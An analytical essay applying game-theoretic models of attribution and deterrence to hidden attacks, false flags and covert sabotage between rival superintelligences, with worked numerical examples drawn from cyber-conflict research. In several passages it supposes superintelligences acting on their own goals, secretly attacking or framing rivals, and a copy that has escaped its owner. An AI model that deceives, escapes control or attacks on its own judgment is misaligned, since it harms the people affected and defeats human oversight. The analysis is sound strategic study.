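# Attribution of Covert Attacks and Deterrence Among Superintelligences

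## Why does deterrence depend on knowing who attacked?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing would-be attackers that it would leave them worse off. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) treat this as central to why the two never went to total war. But retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and with missiles there was little doubt about that. If an attack hides its source, the victim may not know whom to punish, and an attacker who expects to stay unknown has little reason to fear punishment, however severe.

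A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rival superintelligences might secretly attack one another in many ways, such as by engineering a pandemic, breaking into computer networks, slowly sabotaging a rival's factories or research, or disguising an attack as someone else's. A superintelligence may act for a state, in which case retaliation can fall on that state's cities, armed forces and economy as well as on the machine. It may also act for itself, in which case retaliation can threaten only what it values, such as its hardware, its running copies or its progress towards its goals. Goldstein and Salib write about AI in the service of states and do not discuss attackers who hide. Almost nobody has published on hidden attacks between superintelligences of either sort, so the reasoning has to start from deterrence theory, the economics of crime and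 what human states have done to each other.

Attribution also deters only attackers who weigh costs. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) prove that in a game between one attacker and one victim, an attacker whom the victim cannot hurt should always attack, whatever the victim knows. An AI with copies scattered beyond anyone's reach would presumably be in that position, as would one that did not mind its own destruction, so better attribution would not deter either.

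### Punishment, denial and the return address

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, the threat of retaliation after an attack, from deterrence by denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. The Atlantic Council quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who describes denial as convincing an opponent that he will not reach his goals on the battlefield.

Deterrence depends on knowing who attacked only when it relies on the threat of punishment. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) points out that physical contact with the invader sets off a denial defence, so there is little room for misreading the trigger. The article contrasts this with a tripwire, a small force placed in harm's way so that an attack on it will bring retaliation from elsewhere. A fortified border stops whoever crosses it, but a tripwire is useless unless somebody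 then works out whom to retaliate against.

In the best-known statement of the difficulty, Lynn (2010), a US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a missile comes with a "return address" and that a computer virus generally does not. Sensors built to detect launches can see where a ballistic missile came from, and few states own one. Edwards and colleagues likewise say that the source of a massive nuclear strike is easy to establish. An intruder in a computer network can work through hijacked servers in neutral countries and can alter, delete or invent the digital records that might reveal the route. According to the transcript of a talk by Lynn, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy*, a keystroke can circle the world twice in about 300 milliseconds, while identifying the person who pressed the key can take weeks, months or years.

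Punishment deters attackers only to the extent that they expect the victim to identify them correctly. For this reason, Lynn concluded that deterrence in cyberspace would have to rest more on denial than on retaliation. He was too pessimistic about attribution, which states have since become better at. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant cyber activity now has a named culprit.

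### From damage to culprit

Attribution means establishing that an attack took place and who is responsible for it. It has four steps: recognising the attack, tracing the means used, naming the party that ordered it, and convincing others.

A victim must first recognize that it has been attacked, a step that is easy to overlook because most famous attacks were obvious. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* begins with the example of a car that does not slow when the driver brakes. The driver may have hit the wrong pedal, or the software may contain an honest mistake. Investigators look for a culprit only after they conclude that somebody meant harm, and if nobody notices the problem, there is no investigation.

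Lin illustrates the next two steps with an invented case. Someone breaks into a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a machine in Arkansas belonging to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. A computer in Greece controls hers, and the person using it is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of the group is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, they had dinner and the officer mentioned trouble with some activity at a facility in San Francisco, but they did not talk about hacking.

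Even if investigators trace the means perfectly, they get only as far as George's keyboard. Log files cannot show whether George, the gang, the officer or the Russian state is responsible, because that depends on what one man meant by a remark at dinner. Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that uncertainty tends to grow as an inquiry moves from technical questions, such as how the intruder got in, to political ones, such as who wanted the attack and why. As Edwards and colleagues observe, even tracing an attack to a military base does not establish whether the operation was sanctioned or rogue. If states use superintelligences, the same uncertainty would probably arise between a government and its AI. A victim might prove that a rival's AI carried out the attack and still not know whether the rival's government had asked for it.

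A victim can retaliate without convincing anyone else who attacked it, but its allies and bystanders may then mistake the reprisal for the opening attack. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, outside experts were sceptical until the FBI produced further evidence. Edwards and colleagues add that secret methods of attribution invite this kind of doubt.

Attackers can interfere at any of these points, and kinds of hidden attack differ in which point they target. In a covert attack, the victim does not realise it has been attacked, a mistake usually called detection failure. The Stuxnet worm, for example, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage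 during that time. European security researchers eventually found the worm.

In an anonymous attack, the victim can see the harm but not who caused it. In 1998, intruders took sensitive data from US military networks by way of Abu Dhabi as the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Because of the timing, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel who had not tried to frame Iraq.

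In a deniable attack, there is a strong suspect who can still dispute responsibility. The soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied involvement. In a false-flag attack, the attacker also plants evidence against another party. US authorities say that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used North Korean internet addresses to attack computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues note that North Korea was a plausible culprit because it already had a record of such operations.

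### The deterrence condition

How good does attribution have to be? Suppose an attacker gains G from an attack and loses L if the victim retaliates. Let r1 be the chance of punishment if it attacks, and r0 the chance of punishment if it does not. Attacking is then worth G − r1 × L on average. Holding back is worth −r0 × L, which comes to zero only if the victim never punishes an innocent party. The attacker does better by holding back when

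(r1 − r0) × L > G.

General accounts such as *Deterrence theory* leave out r0, the probability of being punished without having attacked. They compare the cost of punishment times its probability with the benefit of the attack times its chance of success. This usefully separates punishment from denial, but it assumes that those who don't attack won't be punished. *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) quotes a passage in which the legal scholar Richard Posner corrected the same omission in criminal law. In Posner's account, deterrence depends on the difference between the expected punishment for committing the crime and the expected punishment for not committing it.

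Take G = 30 and L = 100. The units do not matter, only the ratio.

| r1 | r0 | (r1 − r0) × L | Attacker with G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 100 | holds back |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 45 | holds back |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | attacks |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 25 | attacks |

A victim that catches only half of its attackers can still deter them if it rarely punishes the innocent. In this example, deterrence fails if the chance of punishing an innocent party rises from 0.05 to 0.25, even though the chance of catching a guilty one stays at 0.5. Deterrence weakens by the same amount if the chance of punishing the innocent stays at 0.05 but the chance of catching the guilty falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

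Denial lowers G. Suppose the 30 represents a prize of 60 with an even chance of success. Defences that halve that chance reduce G to 15, which is low enough for even the poor investigator in the third row to deter an attack.

The number r1 combines several probabilities. Suppose the victim recognises 90% of attacks, names the right culprit in 70% of those, and then retaliates in 80% of the cases where it has named the right culprit. The product, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, is about 0.5. The last factor, whether the victim retaliates, has nothing to do with forensics. According to Edwards and colleagues, Syria, which had no good way to respond, made no immediate accusation after Israel destroyed a Syrian nuclear facility.

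Baliga and colleagues derive the same condition inside a model with several suspects. They set L to 1 and let the victim see one of a range of signals, where a signal s stands for all the evidence it has. Attacker i attacks only if its gain exceeds

Σₛ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) × rᵢˢ.

Here πᵢˢ is the probability of signal s if i attacks, π₀ˢ is its probability if nobody does, and rᵢˢ is the probability that the victim retaliates against i after seeing s. A signal helps deterrence only to the extent that an attack makes the signal more likely. If ordinary faults cause a power cut every month, power cuts are nearly useless as a trigger for retaliation, because a victim who retaliates after each one raises r1 and r0 together and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

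These estimates are also the attacker's, since the attacker decides whether to strike. Lin argues that deterrence in cyberspace is possible only because an intruder can never be fully confident of staying hidden. A forensic ability that the victim keeps secret therefore deters nobody, so states have a reason to advertise their abilities and, as Edwards and colleagues remark, to exaggerate them. Soviet nuclear tests left no doubt that the weapons worked, but skill at attribution is harder to demonstrate.

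### Does punishing the innocent really matter?

Economists of law have argued about r0 for two decades. Lando reasonably objects that punishing the wrong person for a real crime does not directly lower deterrence. If a person thinking of robbing a bank decides against it, that robbery never happens, so no court can pin it on him. He might go to prison for a robbery that somebody else commits, but he runs that risk whether or not he becomes a robber himself, so it appears in both r1 and r0 and cancels. A mistake about whether an offense occurred does lower deterrence, at least when the choice is simply to offend or not, as when a faulty speed camera fines a careful driver. Similarly, r0 rises if a victim perceives an attack when there was none, but blaming the wrong culprit for a real attack has no direct effect on deterrence.

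*Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) uses an example to show how punishing the wrong person weakens deterrence. A criminal faces a 0.5 chance of a $50 fine, so the expected fine is $25. If innocent people face a 0.1 chance of the same fine, their expected fine is $5, and the deterrent shrinks to the $20 difference. By Lando's reasoning, mistaken identity would leave the deterrent at $25. But each time the wrong person is convicted, the guilty one goes free. Accounting for this lowers the chance of convicting the guilty from 0.5 to 0.4, which brings the deterrent back to $20.

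Researchers still dispute whether punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty do equal harm to deterrence. *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence* (Lando and Mungan, 2018) again rejects the view that they do. In experiments by Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), participants chose whether to steal from one another under different probabilities of each error. Both errors weakened deterrence, and punishing the innocent weakened it more. Rizzolli and Stanca suggest that this is because people are averse to risk, to loss and to wrongful punishment itself. A superintelligence might have none of these aversions.

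Lando's argument is less reassuring for hidden attacks between a few powerful rivals than for bank robberies, because it requires that it be clear whether a crime has happened. When sabotage can look like an accident, or a pathogen might be natural, a party that has done nothing can still be accused, as with the speed camera.

The number of suspects also affects deterrence. Lando grants that a person may commit a crime partly because he could be suspected even if he left it to someone else. He dismisses the effect as tiny because many people share the risk. With ten other suspects, a 50% chance that somebody else commits the crime and a 10% chance of a wrongful conviction, each suspect's risk is 0.5%. With only one other suspect, it is 5%.

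Lando's cancellation assumes that punishment for somebody else's attack comes on top of punishment for one's own. Garoupa and Rizzolli note that it fails if the two cannot add up, and a victim can destroy a rival only once. A rival that may be destroyed for somebody else's attack therefore has less to lose by attacking. Suppose it expects a 0.3 chance of destruction for something it did not do and, if it survives that, a 0.4 chance of destruction for an attack of its own. Then r0 is 0.3, r1 is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the gap is 0.28. With L at 100, attacking adds 28 to its expected loss, which is less than the gain of 30, so the rival attacks. Without the background risk, attacking would add 40, and the rival would be deterred.

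### When the punishment is destruction

Very high stakes seem at first to make deterrence work even when attribution is poor. If L is 3,000 and G is still 30, r1 only has to exceed r0 by slightly more than 0.01 to deter an attack. The Pentagon official who had written of return addresses reasoned this way in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Issues Cyber Strategy*, he conceded that attribution in cyberspace can be difficult but judged the risk of discovery and response too great for a major nation to launch destructive attacks on the United States.

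The gain may grow with the stakes. A covert attack that permanently removed a superintelligence's only serious rival could be worth nearly as much to it as its own survival, and G/L would then no longer be small.

A victim may also hold back because it is unsure who attacked. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the suspect is guilty. The victim gains B by striking a guilty party and loses C by striking an innocent one, so it prefers to strike when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, which means p is above its retaliation threshold, C/(B + C). The threshold is 0.5 if B and C are equal, and 0.99 if C is 99 times B. Even a victim with no moral scruples has to consider C, because an innocent power with its own second-strike force will use it if struck.

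A more severe threat is therefore less likely to be carried out. Suppose that after an attack the evidence passes the 0.5 mark half the time, but passes 0.99 only once in 200 cases, and leave r0 at zero. If the victim will use a moderate punishment at 0.5, and that punishment inflicts a loss of 100, the attacker's expected loss is 50. This exceeds its gain of 30, so the threat deters it. If the victim instead threatens destruction, a loss of 3,000, but will use it only at 0.99, the expected loss is 15 and the threat fails to deter. Baliga and colleagues show that a victim always benefits from adding a more destructive weapon to the ones it has. Their result assumes that the victim can still use milder punishments, so it doesn't apply to a superintelligence that can retaliate only by destroying its rival.

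## What changes when several parties could have done it?

Deterrence depends on how an attacker's gain compares with the extra risk of punishment that an attack brings. If several parties could have attacked, that extra risk depends on all of them, because a victim that suspects one party more must suspect the others less. Baliga and colleagues worked out the consequences in a model with one victim and any number of suspects. They had states and cyberattacks in mind, but the same mathematics would apply to an engineered virus.

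### The game

The game has two stages. In the first, with probability γ, one of n attackers gets an opportunity to strike. That attacker knows what it would gain, x, in units where the harm it would suffer from retaliation is 1. The victim knows only how likely each value of x is.

The victim then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence. One possible signal is that nothing looks amiss, and Baliga and colleagues assume the victim never retaliates after seeing it. Any other signal might come from an attack by any one of the parties or from no attack at all. Everybody knows how likely each signal is in each case.

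Finally, the victim decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains y from punishing a guilty party, perhaps because this interrupts an ongoing attack, builds a reputation for hitting back or satisfies a wish for revenge. Punishing an innocent party yields y − 1, which is a loss because y is below 1. So y measures the benefit of punishing the guilty relative to the penalty for a mistake. Because y is also smaller than the damage an attack does, the victim would always rather not be attacked.

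To choose, the victim needs the posterior probability that each suspect is guilty. Attacker i gets an opportunity with probability γ/n and takes it with probability pᵢ, so the prior probability that i has attacked is γpᵢ/n. After signal s, Bayes' rule turns this into

βᵢˢ = γpᵢπᵢˢ / [nπ₀ˢ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼˢ − π₀ˢ)],

where πᵢˢ is again the probability of the signal if i attacks and π₀ˢ its probability if nobody does. The top line is the weight of the explanation that i did it. The bottom line adds up the weights of all the explanations, including a false alarm.

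Retaliating against i is worth y − (1 − βᵢˢ) on average, so the victim does it when the posterior βᵢˢ exceeds 1 − y. This is the retaliation threshold C/(B + C) with B = y and C = 1 − y. A victim with y = 1/4 retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure. If y is below 1/2, the victim never punishes two parties for the same attack, because at most one can be more than 50% likely to have done it.

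The formula contains the attack probabilities p as well as the forensic probabilities π, so two victims with identical laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same evidence if they disagree about how likely the suspects were to attack.

### How one suspect shelters another

Suppose A and B are the only suspects, they have equally many opportunities to attack, their attacks leave the same traces, and there are no false alarms. A attacks at 10% of its opportunities and B at 30%, so B is behind three quarters of the attacks. A victim that needs 60% confidence to punish a suspect punishes B every time. If A starts attacking at 30% of its opportunities, each suspect is behind half of the attacks and the victim punishes nobody. B can now attack without being punished, even though its own behaviour and methods have not changed.

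Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, no other attacker becomes less so, and typically they all attack more. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga gives the example of the United States coming to expect attacks from Russia. China or even France could then break in and count on Russia getting the blame.

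When A attacks more often, there are also more attacks for which the victim might wrongly punish B. But B faces that risk whether or not it attacks, so the risk doesn't affect its decision, as in Lando's example of the bank robber.

The attribution model has only one equilibrium, meaning only one set of attack and retaliation probabilities at which no party would gain by changing course. By contrast, some economic models of crime waves allow a spiral in which people commit crimes because others do. More crime stretches the police, which invites more crime, so the same town can settle at either a low or a high crime rate.

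If there were two equilibria, one attacker's attack probability would rise by the largest proportion from the first to the second. That attacker would then receive a larger share of the suspicion after every signal, and the victim would punish it more often. It should therefore attack less, which contradicts the assumption that its attack probability rose. Rising crime uses up police time, but suspicion depends on how likely each explanation is relative to the others. If all the attackers double their attack rates, each is as suspect as before relative to the other attackers, and more suspect relative to a false alarm.

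Mistrust alone could not lead rival superintelligences in this situation to launch a wave of hidden attacks. Their actual circumstances would have to change, such as one party's gains or the quality of the evidence.

The model also shows why a victim cannot ignore suspects that seem harmless. If the victim blamed every attack on the most hostile party, the others could attack without being punished. When attacks by different parties are equally hard to trace, the inherently more aggressive parties still attack more, but the gap is narrower than the difference in their motives alone would produce. Baliga and colleagues use this argument to criticise the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy, which concentrated on China and Russia.

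### When better forensics weakens deterrence

Better evidence ought to help the victim, but Baliga and colleagues construct two cases in which it leads to more attacks.

In one example, Iran is the victim and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. It is equally likely that Israel has an opportunity to attack, that Saudi Arabia does, or that neither does. Israel's gain from attacking is 1 with probability 4/5 and 1/2 otherwise. Saudi Arabia's is 1 with probability 1/2 and 1/4 otherwise. Iran's threshold is 3/4. Iran's evidence works as follows, before and after it gets better at detecting Israeli attacks.

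| Who attacked | Nothing noticed | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the change, each attacker strikes only when its gain is high, so the attack probabilities are 4/5 and 1/2. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with probability 16/21, or about 0.76, just above the threshold. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. Iran therefore punishes Israel after two thirds of its attacks and Saudi Arabia after one third, which is enough to deter each when its gain is low.

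After the change, Iran notices every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. At the old attack rates, only 5 in 13 of the attacks that look Saudi would be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia, now safe, takes every opportunity to attack. Because more of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, the probability that such an attack is Israeli falls from 16/21 to 8/13. Iran stops retaliating for those attacks too, so it never retaliates at all, and Israel also takes every opportunity to attack. Iran's confidence started only slightly above its threshold for retaliating, so the example proves that such a collapse can happen but doesn't show that it is likely.

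The other case needs only one attacker. North Korea would gain 1/3 by attacking the United States, whose threshold is 1/2. An alarm, such as traffic from North Korean servers, follows 3/4 of attacks and goes off in 1/4 of the periods without one. If North Korea always attacked, the United States would punish it after every alarm, and North Korea would do better to stop. But if it never attacked, the United States would ignore the alarms, which would make attacking worthwhile. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks just often enough that an alarm raises the probability of an attack to 1/2, leaving the United States undecided about whether to punish. Since an alarm is three times as likely with an attack as without one, the prior odds of an attack must be 1 to 3, which is a probability of 1/4.

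American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in 1/4 of attacks and never otherwise, so its absence is some evidence that North Korea didn't attack. An alarm without the snippet now follows only 1/2 of attacks but still occurs in 1/4 of quiet periods, so its likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 2. The United States is now undecided about retaliating after such an alarm when the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 2, and the attack probability rises to 1/3. The United States always retaliates when it finds the snippet, but the expected punishment from this is only 1/4, less than North Korea's gain from attacking. After alarms without the snippet, the chance of retaliation falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

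The United States has strictly more information than before, since it could recover its old evidence by ignoring the snippet, but it cannot credibly promise to do so. Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is usually a mistake. In this example, though, that advice holds only while the snippet is rare. If we extend the arithmetic, the attack probability rises towards 3/8 as the share of attacks that leave the snippet approaches a third. Above a third, it drops to zero, because punishment based on the snippet alone then outweighs North Korea's gain from attacking. If superintelligent investigators steadily improved forensics, deterrence might weaken for a while and then suddenly become complete.

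Both examples depend on attackers knowing how the victim's evidence works. If the victim improves its evidence secretly, the improvement cannot embolden anyone, and it makes retaliation more accurate. That accuracy can leave the victim better off even when a known improvement invites more attacks, unless each attack is very damaging, as an attack between superintelligences presumably would be.

### Improvements that always help

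Baliga and colleagues also prove a general test for changes in the evidence. If, with attack probabilities held fixed, an attack would add at least as much to each attacker's risk of punishment under the new evidence as under the old, then none of them will attack more. Four kinds of change pass this test.

- Reducing false alarms. Each remaining alarm is then stronger evidence of an attack, and an attack does more to raise the chance of an alarm.
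- Detecting attacks that the victim used to miss, provided that the new evidence never leads it to punish the wrong party. If Stuxnet had contained some feature unique to American operations, Iran would have gained by learning to look for it.
- Detecting more attacks of every kind, provided that this does not affect how well the victim tells the suspects apart.
- Losing sight of attacks that the victim notices but cannot pin on the culprit with enough confidence to punish it.

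The last of these sounds perverse, but *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay for general readers by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, explains that such attacks go unpunished anyway and that noticing them only casts doubt on the evidence against everyone else. This result concerns only deterrence. A victim also cannot contain an intruder or an epidemic it has failed to notice, and for the most serious attacks containment may matter more than deterrence.

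### Whom a false flag imitates

In an extension of the model, one attacker can disguise its attacks as another party's. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate a party that is more aggressive, easier to imitate, easier to detect and easier to identify.

An impostor prefers to imitate an easily identified party because that party's real attacks make the imitation more believable. If North Korea's own attacks nearly always look North Korean, then evidence that looks North Korean is very often genuine, and an impostor's attack is easily mistaken for a real one. This works less well with a party that usually covers its tracks, since few of the traces pointing to it are genuine. Baliga and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for intrusions traced to China.

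The result implies that a superintelligence that made its operations easy to trace, perhaps to reassure its rivals, could become the one they most often frame for their own attacks. It could avoid this only if its traces were also hard to forge, as a record signed with a secret cryptographic key would be. A recognisable style of writing code would probably not be enough, because another superintelligence could learn to imitate it.

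Only one attacker in this extension can imitate others. If several could, each would want to imitate whichever party the rest were imitating, so the model would no longer have a single solution.

### Weaker and stronger punishments

In this model, a more destructive weapon always helps the victim because, at each level of evidence, the victim either responds as before or switches to a response that is worse for the attacker. Baliga and colleagues see this as some support for the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation against devastating non-nuclear attacks, including cyberattacks. They add that the model leaves out objections such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

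Acquiring a second, weaker weapon can weaken deterrence. Suppose the victim has a weapon that inflicts a loss of 1. The victim gains 0.4 from using it but loses 1 if it hits the wrong party, so it retaliates when its posterior that the suspect is guilty exceeds 0.6. It then acquires a milder weapon that inflicts a loss of 0.2, gains it 0.3, and loses it 0.5 if the suspect is innocent. The victim now prefers the milder weapon whenever the posterior is between 0.4 and 0.8. Attackers whose evidence puts the posterior between 0.4 and 0.6 now receive a light punishment instead of none, but those between 0.6 and 0.8 receive only a fifth of their previous punishment. If most attacks fall in the upper range, deterrence weakens overall.

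A victim in this position would like to promise never to use the milder weapon. Yet a superintelligence whose only weapon was annihilation might almost never retaliate. Whether milder options help therefore depends on how good the evidence usually is, and they help most when it is seldom strong enough to justify anything harsher.

### Committing in advance

The victim decides whether to retaliate after the attack, when it is too late to deter it. It then weighs only the benefit of punishing against the harm of a mistake. Before the attack, it would have wanted attackers to expect more retaliation than this. Baliga and colleagues show that if the victim can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, no attacker attacks more than it would have otherwise, and each faces a higher chance of retaliation after at least some signals.

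The best policy can also be more lenient after other signals. In the paper's example, a lone attacker has an opportunity half the time, and its gain is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1. Strong evidence appears with probability 1/2 after an attack and 1/6 after an uneventful period. Middling evidence appears with probability 1/3 in both cases. The victim's y is equally likely to be 3/5 or 1/5.

Without commitment, the attacker takes every opportunity. The victim punishes after both middling and strong evidence, but only when y is 3/5, which happens half the time. Punishment after middling evidence does not deter attacks, because an attack does not make such evidence more likely. Punishment after strong evidence adds (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6 to the attacker's expected loss, which is less than the smaller of its two possible gains.

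If the victim can commit to a policy, it ignores middling evidence and punishes with probability 3/4 after strong evidence. This adds 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 to the attacker's expected loss, just enough to deter it when its gain is small. The attacker now takes half of its opportunities to attack.

But as attacks become rarer, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false. Commitment lowers the probability of guilt given strong evidence from 3/4 to 1/2, so half of the punishments based on that evidence fall on a party that did nothing. A state might accept this if the punishment were a brief cyberattack. But if the punishment were destroying a rival superintelligence, the policy would be monstrous, and an innocent rival that knew of it would have a strong motive to strike first.

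A commitment to retaliate works best when it rests on the most informative evidence. Baliga and colleagues therefore oppose a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, two American writers on cyber war, to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, and retaliating on that basis would punish many innocent parties.

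They also argue that the victim should aim its threats at the attackers it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. An attacker that stands to gain far more than it could lose will attack despite the threat. But a small increase in risk can sway an attacker that is nearly indifferent between attacking and not, or whose attacks are easy to trace. Once that attacker stops, the victim can more confidently attribute any further attacks to the others.

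States commit themselves to retaliation by publishing doctrine and by letting commanders retaliate without permission. A superintelligence might commit itself more firmly by handing retaliation to a system it could not later override. This would deter rivals only if they could check that the system existed and worked as described.

### Claiming to be strong

An attacker also has to believe that the victim can hurt it. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) consider a victim that cannot prove this. Many cyber weapons rely on unknown software flaws, and demonstrating a weapon would lead the other side to repair the flaw it uses. The victim is either strong or weak, and it can claim to be either without giving anything up. It faces a single attacker and detects attacks imperfectly.

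An earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), begins with the simpler case in which the attacker knows the victim's strength. If the punishment is harsh enough, the attack probability settles at

π₂w / (π₁r + π₂w),

where π₁ is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, π₂ the chance of a false alarm, r the benefit of punishing a guilty party and w the cost of punishing an innocent one. With π₁ = 0.9, π₂ = 0.1, r = 0.5 and w = 1, it is about 0.18. The severity of the punishment does not appear in the formula. Making a harsh punishment harsher only means that the victim carries it out less often. False alarms, on the other hand, matter a great deal. As long as they can happen, the attack probability stays above zero. It reaches zero only if every alarm is genuine.

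If the attacker does not know the victim's strength, the victim cannot be relied on to report it truthfully. If the attacker believed every claim, weak victims would have a reason to claim strength, or in some cases strong victims would have a reason to feign weakness. Claims can still carry some information. Under certain conditions, a strong victim always claims to be strong, while a weak one sometimes bluffs. In one numerical example, this lowers the probability of attack from 0.772 to 0.715, compared with an equilibrium where claims carry no information.

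In another example, the claims raise the attack probability from 0.260 to 0.729, but the victim is slightly better off, with an expected payoff of −0.249 instead of −0.260. When attacks are common, the victim less often punishes an innocent party, and the extra attacks come mostly when the victim is strong and has most to gain from retaliating. This result probably has little bearing on superintelligent rivals, because a strong victim in the example recovers 90% of its losses by retaliating, while a party crippled by a hidden attack would be unlikely to recover anything.

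### Accusing in public

Naming the culprit is a separate decision from punishing it, and Edwards and colleagues modelled when it makes sense. In their game, the attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not, and the victim may or may not know which. Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains the victim g. Blaming an invulnerable one costs it C, since it looks powerless or invites reprisal. Saying nothing costs n, for instance because the public is angry at the lack of response. A victim that is unsure should blame the attacker if the probability v that it is vulnerable exceeds

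(C − n) / (g + C).

This is close to the retaliation threshold, except that the harm from staying silent (n) lowers the confidence required. With C = 10, g = 5 and n = 1, the victim needs to be 60% sure. If public anger raises n to 4, the victim needs to be only 40% sure.

A victim that knows its attacker is invulnerable should still accuse it if silence would hurt the victim more than a futile accusation. Edwards and colleagues interpret the American response to the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails this way. The government named Russia as public pressure grew, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would have any effect. For Japan, accusation was worse than silence when China stopped exporting rare earths to it during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan had no good way to respond and did not accuse China directly.

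Edwards and colleagues also write that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attribution. Their results support this less than the wording suggests. A vulnerable attacker strikes if it thinks the victim is probably ignorant and hesitant, but holds back if it knows the victim is well informed, provided that blame would hurt it more than the attack would benefit it. Alexander Furnas, a co-author, draws the more plausible lesson in the University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* He says that mutual deterrence will work better the closer attribution in cyber conflict comes to attribution in conventional war.

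Edwards and colleagues conclude that very unequal attribution abilities increase the risk of conflict, and that peace is more stable if both sides are good at attribution. A party that cannot identify its attackers, when its rival can, is likely to become a victim and so has little to lose by attacking first. If only one superintelligence had a breakthrough in forensics, the breakthrough could therefore be dangerous even if that superintelligence had no aggressive plans.

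### Would superintelligences fit the model?

Several of Baliga and colleagues' assumptions would probably suit superintelligences better than they suit governments. One is that each party knows how the victim's evidence works. Superintelligent rivals would study one another's forensics closely, and Baliga and colleagues expect the same effects if attackers observe the victim's forensics imperfectly. A breakthrough would break the assumption for as long as it stayed hidden.

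The players also update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Human officials might overlook what the absence of a clue implies. A government that did so would keep retaliating as before and avoid the problem in the North Korean example. A superintelligence would draw the inference, and its rivals would know that it would, so the perverse effects might be stronger than they are among people.

Punishing the wrong party must also hurt the punisher. It would if the innocent rival could hit back or if other powers would turn on the punisher. But a superintelligence might regard the loss of any rival, guilty or not, as a gain. Its threshold for punishing a rival would then be zero, and it would have no reason to wait for an attack.

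The assumption that the victim can always respond is much less secure. If an attack has a 60% chance of destroying the victim's ability to respond, the chance of retaliation falls to 40% of what it would otherwise be, however good the evidence. A victim that survives may also have no reason to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues assume that punishing a known culprit is worthwhile so that they can study attribution on its own. But after a decisive attack, there may be nothing left to interrupt and no future attackers to deter. People would still want revenge, but a superintelligence might not, in which case it would need to have committed itself to retaliating before the attack.

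The list of suspects may also be incomplete. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, points out that the models of Baliga, Edwards, Welburn and their colleagues all treat the set of players as known. A superintelligence built in secret, or a copy that had escaped its owner, would not be on anyone's list. In the Iranian example, allowing a 10% chance that an unknown party was responsible lowers the posterior for Israel from 0.76 to 0.69, which is below the threshold, so Iran would no longer retaliate. Every known suspect would then benefit from sustaining the belief that an unknown party might exist.

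Dam studies a different decision, whether to strike a party that one has located, but its result shows how much an unknown party can matter. Suppose a known aggressor will attack an agent at every step, so striking first is clearly best if nobody else is around. Over two further steps, the agent can be sure that striking is still better, whatever else it believes, only if it puts the chance of an unseen party intervening at 0.445 or less. This limit falls to 0.398 over six steps and 0.039 over two hundred. The limits assume the worst possible beliefs about what the unseen party would do, so they could be higher for an agent with some idea of the unseen party's motives.

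Baliga and colleagues' model allows only one party to attack at a time. They justify this by assuming that opportunities to attack arise independently, so two never coincide exactly. The model also works with simultaneous attacks if the damage adds up and the evidence about each attack is separate. Superintelligences could make both conditions fail by planning a joint attack, or by waiting for a rival to attack and using the confusion to hide an attack of their own.

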